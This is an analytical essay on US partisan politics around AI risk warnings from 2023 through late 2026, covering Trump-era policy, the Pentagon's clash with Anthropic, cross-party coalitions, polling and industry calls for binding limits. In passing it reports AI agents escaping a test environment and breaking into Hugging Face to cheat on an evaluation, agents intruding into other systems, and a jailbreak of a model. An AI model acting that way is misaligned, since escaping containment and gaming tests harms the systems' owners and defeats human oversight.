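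The order also dealt with discrimination, workers' rights and the immigration of skilled workers. In the state-level study's terms, Biden had joined a new technical problem to several old disputes. This helped reassure Democrats who cared more about present harms, but it also gave Republicans reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk to oppose the order.

That week the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. According to Politico, researchers close to effective altruism largely dominated his government's work on advanced AI. So a network that conservative media in the United States called left-wing was advising Britain's Conservative government.

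Trump promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge, describing the order as a threat to innovation that imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Republican politicians and voters now had a clear signal from their party to oppose the order, which contained the main federal safety rules. Until then, a Republican could support safety rules without contradicting the party, as Josh Hawley had when he proposed AI licences with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal.

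The 2024 Republican platform did not mention Hinton, effective altruism or extinction. Republicans were rejecting a Democratic president's executive order on AI, and much of what they disliked in it had not come from the people warning of catastrophe. But Biden's order also contained the safety-testing provisions, so those ended too when Trump revoked it in January 2025.

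## AI risk warnings, January 2025 to August 2026: party lines and cross-party alliances

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025. Three weeks later, Vice President Vance told an international summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*. The summit series had begun at Bletchley Park as meetings on AI safety, but the French hosts called theirs the AI Action Summit.

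The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff continued to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the administration apparently disliked the name more than the work. Britain's Labour government had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February, which suggests that "safety" was losing favour on the left as well.

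Conservatives first called AI "woke" because of its output. In 2024 Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models free of ideological bias. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, used the word more broadly. Kahn (2026) recounts in *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* that Sacks accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" by supporting state laws, and said "committed leftists" ran the company. Sacks also accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture.

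Sacks was therefore accusing Anthropic of both political bias and self-interest. He had been warning about regulatory capture by leading AI companies since 2023, before his quarrel with Anthropic. The "woke AI" charge fitted the laws less well. In September 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a narrower successor to SB 1047, with Anthropic's support. The new law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, neither of which affects a chatbot's politics.

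Anthropic's critics could cite a Facebook post in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reportedly called Trump "a feudal warlord" and urged friends to vote for Kamala Harris. The company also hired several officials from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, meanwhile became the largest donor to Trump's main political committee.

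### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in such uses but would not let a supplier set limits. On 27 February 2026 Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products at once, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors.

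Trump and Hegseth both applied political labels to Anthropic. Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" in a post quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In a statement reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, Hegseth mocked the company's "defective altruism", a pun on effective altruism, and accused "unelected tech executives" of trying to control the military. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had made almost the same complaint about AI companies.

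The dispute was also about the contract itself. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purpose" wording that Anthropic had refused, in a contract noting that existing laws and policies ruled out the two disputed uses. But OpenAI also had much better relations with the White House, so comparing the companies cannot show whether politics or flexibility on the contract mattered more.

The contract does not as easily explain why the punishment was so severe, since the Pentagon could have found another supplier. In March Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation and the wider federal ban (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). According to MeriTalk, Lin found that the department's own records cited Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press", and called the punishment "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". The California court ruled against the Pentagon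 again in August. But in September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 to uphold a separate designation made under another law. The majority said the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Lin's finding was about retaliation for public criticism, which an outspoken conservative company might also have suffered. In a message to staff that leaked in March, Amodei similarly blamed the hostility on Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump or praise him, its support for regulation, its frankness about matters such as job losses, and its refusal to give up its limits. Kahn thinks he was probably right. If so, "radical left" partly meant "disloyal". Amodei later apologised for the message's tone, and Anthropic hired a Republican-leaning lobbying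 firm and several former Trump officials.

### The 99–1 vote

Many of Trump's supporters were already uneasy about his alliance with the AI industry. In spring 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill, the same law that cut the clean energy credits. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the resulting revolt. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known about the moratorium when she voted for the bill. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared the moratorium would undo protections for children that her legislature had just passed. Seventeen Republican governors wrote that they supported American dominance in AI but could not accept losing the power to protect their citizens.

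Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who wanted the moratorium, negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years and add exemptions. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a popular podcast host, was among those who protested to Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, then proposed removing the moratorium, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

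Like the 95–0 vote before Kyoto, the vote to remove the moratorium exaggerated how much senators agreed. Cruz himself voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. Others could object on behalf of children, musicians or states' rights without believing that AI might escape human control. Uniting people against a proposal is also easier than uniting them behind an alternative. In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold funds from them (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*). The order could not repeal state laws, but it let Trump pursue much the same goal without the Senate.

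### Recruiting conservatives and churches

In 2023 the organisers of the extinction statement had found few prominent American conservatives to sign it. The Future of Life Institute had much more success recruiting them for its statement of 22 October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, also signed, as did Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

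The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted from 100% the 5% who supported the current, unregulated approach, which would count undecided respondents as opponents.

For its next project, the institute involved its allies earlier. In January 2026 it brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans without telling them who else was coming, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Union officials and progressive organisers sat with church leaders and Trump supporters. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, the coalition's members drafted their text in workshops and ratified it together.

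The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warned of harm to "childhood and family, faith, and community" as well as to jobs and national security. Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026) describes its 33 principles, which include criminal liability for some executives and no legal personhood for AI. The American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders supported the declaration. Coalition members had different reasons for joining.

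| Group | What its members feared |
|---|---|
| Populists such as Bannon | Lost jobs, and technology executives whom nobody could restrain |
| Parents and family groups | Chatbots that exploit children or encourage self-harm |
| Evangelical Christians | Machines displacing people, whom God made in his own image |
| Trade unions | Employers replacing workers, and power passing to a few companies |
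| AI safety researchers | Systems that nobody can control |

Emphasising family and work made sense because the public was less worried about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked extinction lowest among their concerns about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But this emphasis also lets a government satisfy most of the coalition without doing anything about loss of control. In March 2026, for example, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from AI companions.

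The allies also disagreed about how fast AI should advance. Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly", not to slow down. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that building a machine greater than the human mind was among the "most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake. Safety testing might satisfy the ministers, but it would not resolve Allen's objection to building such a machine at all.

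### Humans First changes sides

One attempt to unite left and right in a single organisation lasted a month. In March 2026 Humans First held a meeting in a New York church hall with Allen and an organiser known for his work in the Sunrise Movement, a climate group opposed to Trump. By April it had become an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" led by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise Trump's rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that left and right had different vocabularies and worked in completely different ways. Separate organisations could still ask for the same law, each speaking to its own side.

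In May more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models before release. The signers compared AI to aviation and nuclear systems and praised the "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" Trump had shown. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes their complaint about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. Their demand for approval before release went further than anything in Biden's order, but they presented it as an America First policy.

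These should have been ideal unexpected messengers, but the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that Humans First had grown out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy. Some Trump supporters called the group "astroturf", meaning a campaign by wealthy interests posing as a popular movement. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* reported that the signatories also included a Future of Life Institute employee.

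Kremer said the group had separated from the center before she joined and had taken no money from Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz. Her record as a Trump supporter was real, whoever first funded the group. But if listeners think donors recruited conservatives to deliver a message the donors had already written, they can infer much less about the danger from the speaker's politics.

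### Rival political committees

In August 2025 Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and others pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Woolf reports that they planned to target politicians sceptical of AI. That November two former congressmen, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, launched a rival network called Public First to support candidates who wanted safeguards. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026.

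Neither side wanted to leave its cause to one party. Both the industry's largest committee and Public First set up separate arms for Democratic and Republican candidates. But the spending made it easier to label each side as serving its funders' interests. Opponents of regulation could point to Anthropic's money, and supporters to the much larger sum from its competitors. The Future of Life Institute also launched an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which had Senate elections in 2026.

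### Politicians divide more than voters

In 2024 House leaders appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, who agreed on 85 recommendations. By June 2026 the news site NOTUS found much less agreement. Its journalist Anusha Mathur collected public statements and bills from 256 members of Congress and classified each as positive, critical or mixed on AI. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. In each party, fewer than 15% held the opposite view.

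Mathur asked every member to check the classification and moved about a dozen Democrats from "critical" to "mixed" after they or their staff objected. The survey probably still makes Congress look more divided than it is. More than half of the members had said too little to classify, and people with strong views tend to speak up. The survey also usually counted support for safeguards as criticism of AI, so a member who admired the technology and wanted it tested could be classified as critical.

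The Democrat Seth Magaziner said Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress". Magaziner has a partisan reason to blame Trump, but the Republican Vince Fong also described Trump's leadership on AI as critical. Democrats were already much keener than Republicans on formal regulation in the 2021 survey of state legislators, so Trump widened a difference that existed before he took a position.

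Voters look less divided, depending on what pollsters ask. The Axios Harris Poll 100 rates the reputations of well-known companies. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* reports a 2025 Pew survey on worry and trust. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters about specific rules. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports the results.

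| Share who | Democrats | Republicans | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| are more concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | Pew, 2025 |
| trust the US government to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | Pew, 2025 |
| have become more positive about AI in the past year | 35% | 44% | Axios Harris, 2026 |
| expect AI to harm their careers and wages | 40% | 32% | Axios Harris, 2026 |
| want regulatory guardrails | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute, 2026 |
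| want mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | AI Policy Institute, 2026 |

The institute has an interest in finding large majorities, and its questions apparently did not mention what the rules might cost. Few people would object to a guaranteed off switch, which 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted. Its finding that the parties are close is more believable, because Pew, which does not campaign for regulation, found them equally worried. In 2021 and 2023 Republicans had been about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, so the gap between the parties' voters had closed while their representatives were moving apart.

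People who share a worry about AI can still disagree about whom to trust to regulate it. In Pew's survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with a third of Republicans, while Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the American government to do so. Trump was in office when Pew asked, so a Democrat could want strict rules but not want his administration to write them.

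Trust in companies depends partly on whom their leaders support. In 2024 OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats, but by 2026 the gap was 12 points. Most other AI companies had also become more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, but Anthropic's gap was only 1 point. Trump's attacks on Anthropic may have prevented a similar shift, though the poll cannot rule out that people simply knew less about the company.

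Some differences that look political have other causes. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that Democrats used AI more at work than Republicans, largely because of their education and occupations. Fear of losing a job to AI did not differ significantly between the parties through 2025, but by early 2026 a gap of 4.2 percentage points had appeared that education and occupation did not explain.

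Voters who agree about AI put little pressure on Congress if few of them choose a candidate because of it. The super PACs can offer money to friendly candidates and threaten the others. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that this spending "obviously affects members of Congress". This spending might help explain why so many Democrats asked Mathur not to call them critical.

### Export controls and approved partners

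The administration began to change course after Anthropic revealed on 7 April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. By early May officials were considering a government review of new models before release. The Humans First letter came later in May, so it may have encouraged the officials but cannot have given them the idea.

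| Date in 2026 | What the administration did |
|---|---|
| Early June | Created a voluntary vetting process by executive order |
| 12 June | Imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Relaxed the controls on Mythos, and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners |
| 30 June | Lifted the remaining controls on Anthropic's models |

DW reports that the government justified the June controls by citing the danger of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety rules. Someone had found a jailbreak for Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that the controls barred foreign nationals from using either model and that Anthropic took both offline to comply. More than 100 independent security experts called for the controls to end, arguing that other models could already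 do what the jailbreak allowed. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) reports that access began to return on 1 July, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards.

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had effectively created a licensing system without a law or published criteria. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives who had supported deregulation now considered this worse than anything Biden had proposed. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". He argued that officials lacked the experts they now needed because they had dismissed the risks. Criticism from a former Biden adviser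 might be expected, but Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, also called the controls arbitrary in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

Political labels affected how officials treated Anthropic but do not fully explain the restrictions. When the company asked the security expert Katie Moussouris to check the jailbreak research, a former White House aide pointed out that her X profile listed her pronouns and showed her in a hat supporting Democrats. Neither detail was relevant to whether her assessment was right. But the administration also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, despite Brockman's donations. It treated Anthropic more harshly, placing legal controls on models already in use, after Amodei refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

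The Washington Examiner opinion article *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America* still accused Anthropic of "begging" for government intervention to further its own interests, even though the first controls had hurt the company. Anthropic's warnings may well have encouraged officials to step in. But regulatory capture should have produced rules that favoured Anthropic, and instead it lost access to its own market for more than two weeks.

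### The employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. A week later more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that companies might soon automate AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development.

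The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wanted a neutral way to check that everyone was following the same rules, because a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all held back.

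Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reproduces the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and praises its careful wording, because "pacing" avoided the associations of "pause" and people could sign without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours much stronger action, objected that the wording played down the danger. He thought "emerging risks" could mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity, and that readers would probably think of the milder meaning.

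The organisers drew support from rival companies. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Shortly after publication, a little under half of the signatures came from Anthropic. By a rough count based on LinkedIn profiles, about 10% of its staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was absent. The number of signatures had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026).

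Critics could no longer dismiss the warning as the work of one "woke" company. Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI, signed too, and said it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down. But like everyone else on the list, he worked for a company with a stake in the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape its wording, and he had also discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. OpenAI's involvement gave the signatories better access to the administration than Anthropic had on its own, but it also made it easier to portray an employees' appeal as company lobbying.

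## AI risk warnings, September to December 2026: company leaders ask for limits

By the second week of September 2026, former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had alarmed many people in Washington by saying that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, backed him and put the chance of human extinction at more than 10%. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) called the result "mass panic".

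On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and progress had become much faster since about the summer, and because he was disturbed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

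Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, much as bank supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei warned that parts of the second would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

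Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call to slow AI development the same day, according to Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported its direction. Trump had called Anthropic "radical left" in February, but that label did not fit the whole group. Musk had campaigned for Trump, and OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

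### Replies from Washington

Trump dismissed the warnings the next day. Speaking in Ireland, he blamed "a lot of negative forces" for raising things he said would not happen, and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, wrote that it was unclear who these "negative forces" were, since the heads of America's leading AI companies were now among those calling for a slowdown.

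David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, objected to the remedy. He replied that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. The conservative site Townhall carried his reply under the headline *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

Sacks's test of the companies' sincerity was reasonable, but he did not answer the employees' July argument that a company slowing down alone would fall behind its rivals.

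House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated Sacks's argument and rejected an emergency moratorium, though he was more open to legislation than Trump was. He told NBC that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but he did not want Congress to rush into rules it did not understand. He asked for Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies to meet as soon as possible.

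Democrats agreed that AI was an urgent issue but disagreed about what to do. Barack Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority, and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called a meeting of his members to discuss options. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and send violators to prison for up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a bipartisan committee that could subpoena witnesses, and Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to submit its models to federal safety reviews. Democratic voters could learn from their leaders to worry about AI, but not which remedy to support.

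### Republicans who wanted restraint

Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said Amodei's new warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so government could catch up. Trump's attacks on Anthropic evidently had not stopped every Republican from listening to its chief executive. But Rogers was running in a swing state, where promising to restrain AI might also win votes.

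Some other Republicans had already supported limits on AI. Senator Josh Hawley, who was investigating AI's "existential risk", had proposed licences for AI companies in 2023. Steve Bannon had signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, so he was already on the same side as Sanders when both called for more oversight in mid-September (Hale 2026, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*).

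John Thune's position mattered more, because as Republican leader of the Senate he largely controlled which bills came to a vote. He and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. The plan was much narrower than a ban or a pause, so Republicans had less reason to oppose it. It would still have needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

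### A "morally binding" accord

Johnson got his meeting on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

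The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The companies also promised to keep their AI from hacking into other systems, The Straits Times reports.

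The reported terms do not limit how fast a company may advance or let the government stop a dangerous release. A company that breaks its promises faces embarrassment but no legal penalty. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which could be stricter. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

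The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Until then, "superintelligence" had usually meant a future system far beyond human ability, which is what Sanders and the signatories of the 2025 statement wanted to ban. The change makes a ban on superintelligence sound like a ban on all AI, whether or not Trump intended that.

On 29 September Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). By late October the Force was developing a process for companies to report safety incidents, but the companies found the process confusing.

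The company leaders had won a quick response from an administration that had shown little interest in outside scientists' warnings about losing control of AI. But the response was mostly the meeting and self-restraint that Sacks and Johnson had already suggested. Earlier warnings had achieved more under Biden. Seven companies made voluntary safety promises to him in July 2023, two months after scientists and company heads signed the extinction statement. His executive order that October made some safety reporting compulsory.

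The leaders' access to the White House also had a practical cause. Only the companies could promise to change how they train and test their models, so a president who wanted self-regulation had to deal with them. He also had reason to act that month because OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the midterm elections were five weeks away.

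### "Please shut up"

By late October, politicians in both parties were losing patience with the people warning them. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that even officials who favoured AI wished the industry's leaders would stop talking and build their products safely.

Republicans complained that the executives frightened people. Senator John Curtis, who had founded the Conservative Climate Caucus, said the executives were failing to explain AI's value to the public and that it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary" and accused him of wreaking havoc on "the public SI discourse" ("SI" abbreviates Trump's new term).

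Some Republicans found the executives too alarming, while Democrats objected more to their wealth and their closeness to Trump. Some Democrats also found them too complacent. Representative Ro Khanna said that Altman and others were asking the world to accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits, and that nobody could trust billionaires to keep people safe. Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to make the industry's political donations an election issue.

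Officials had a more specific grievance against Anthropic. At the White House meeting in September, Amodei did not mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials about them on 8 October and published a blog post on the evening of Friday 9 October. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished reviewing the incidents.

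Anthropic caused further confusion with a draft AI safety bill that would have let federal law override state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed. Anthropic said it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed strict federal rules. The draft also defined a catastrophic incident as one causing at least 50 deaths. Laws in California and elsewhere also define AI catastrophes partly by the number of deaths. A senior Anthropic policy official later retreated from parts of the draft. Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York state assembly, was similarly suspicious of OpenAI. He called its proposals vague and said it ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating.

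These complaints were about the companies' conduct, so choosing a conservative or liberal messenger would not have answered them. If a company keeps quiet about real incidents, people also have less reason to feel safe when it says nothing.

### What the public thought

Several polls in September showed that most Americans wanted more caution.

| Poll in September 2026 | Whom it asked | Results |
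|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen, 16–17 and 20 September | 1,074 likely voters | 64% wanted government to regulate AI, and 26% wanted it to stay out of the way |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September | A national sample | 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing down would be good |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% said AI was developing too quickly, and 8% too slowly |

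*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the AP-NORC results by party. Among Democrats, 76% thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority.

The year before, the Pew Research Center had found Democrats and Republicans equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have opened a gap since then, but the two polls asked different questions, and someone can worry about AI without thinking it should advance more slowly. The 22-point gap in the later poll is close to the gap Gallup found in 2001 on whether humans were causing global warming, which later tripled. The AI gap may not widen in the same way, but agreement between majorities of both parties did not stop the climate gap from widening.

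The polls conflict on which party people trusted to handle AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gives the Democrats a "significant advantage". AP-NORC found almost no difference, with 23% trusting the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Given the poll's stated margin of error, that 2-point difference is uncertain by about 4 points, so either party could have been ahead.

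Rasmussen interviewed likely voters, while AP-NORC interviewed adults in general, many of whom do not vote. AP-NORC also let people answer that neither party could do a good job, and 39% did. If many of those people lean towards the Democrats when they have to choose, both polls could be right. Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI.

### Proposals for binding limits

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Four weeks later, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leading AI companies again asked for limits. In a second essay, Amodei set out five principles for a law (Stanton 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Most of them would legally require what the September accord left to the companies or did not cover.

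| | September accord | Amodei's proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing and reporting risks | Internal controls and monitoring | A risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing | Independent auditors | Compulsory tests by government agencies or bodies they license |
| Access for outsiders | Outside evaluators | Evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee |
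| AI that improves AI | No limit reported | A waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build the next one |
| Overall speed | No limit reported | Limits on how quickly capabilities advance across the industry |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Left to the company | Government power to block its release, or its training and use inside the company |

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the proposed waiting period at 60 to 90 days. Amodei also wanted the government to follow a defined procedure when it blocked a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Anthropic had reason to ask for this after the sudden export controls in June. Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips and data centres, and stronger measures against model theft, to keep China from catching up while American companies slowed down.

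The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes these as limits the AI labs would agree among themselves. Amodei, by contrast, insisted that only a law could make every company comply.

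Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei's ideas were received coldly outside Anthropic. This described Washington conservatives more accurately than it described the other AI companies.

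### Regulatory capture, from the right and the left

Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that giant companies could afford its fixed costs but start-ups could not, and that it could not work for the many small custom models that businesses were adopting. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A compliance bill of $20 million is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and all the revenue of one that takes in $20 million. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), the Patriot Post, another conservative outlet, similarly asked who would benefit most from the rules.

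Writers on the left had made the same accusation in September. Wimbish and Dayen suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down because they were spending their investors' money so quickly, and they called the proposed coordination between companies "cartelization". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. The company had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

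Critics may suspect that a company wants to slow down because it is short of money or because it is ahead, but evidence for one motive tends to weaken the case for the other. They can call the company self-interested without agreeing on what its interest is.

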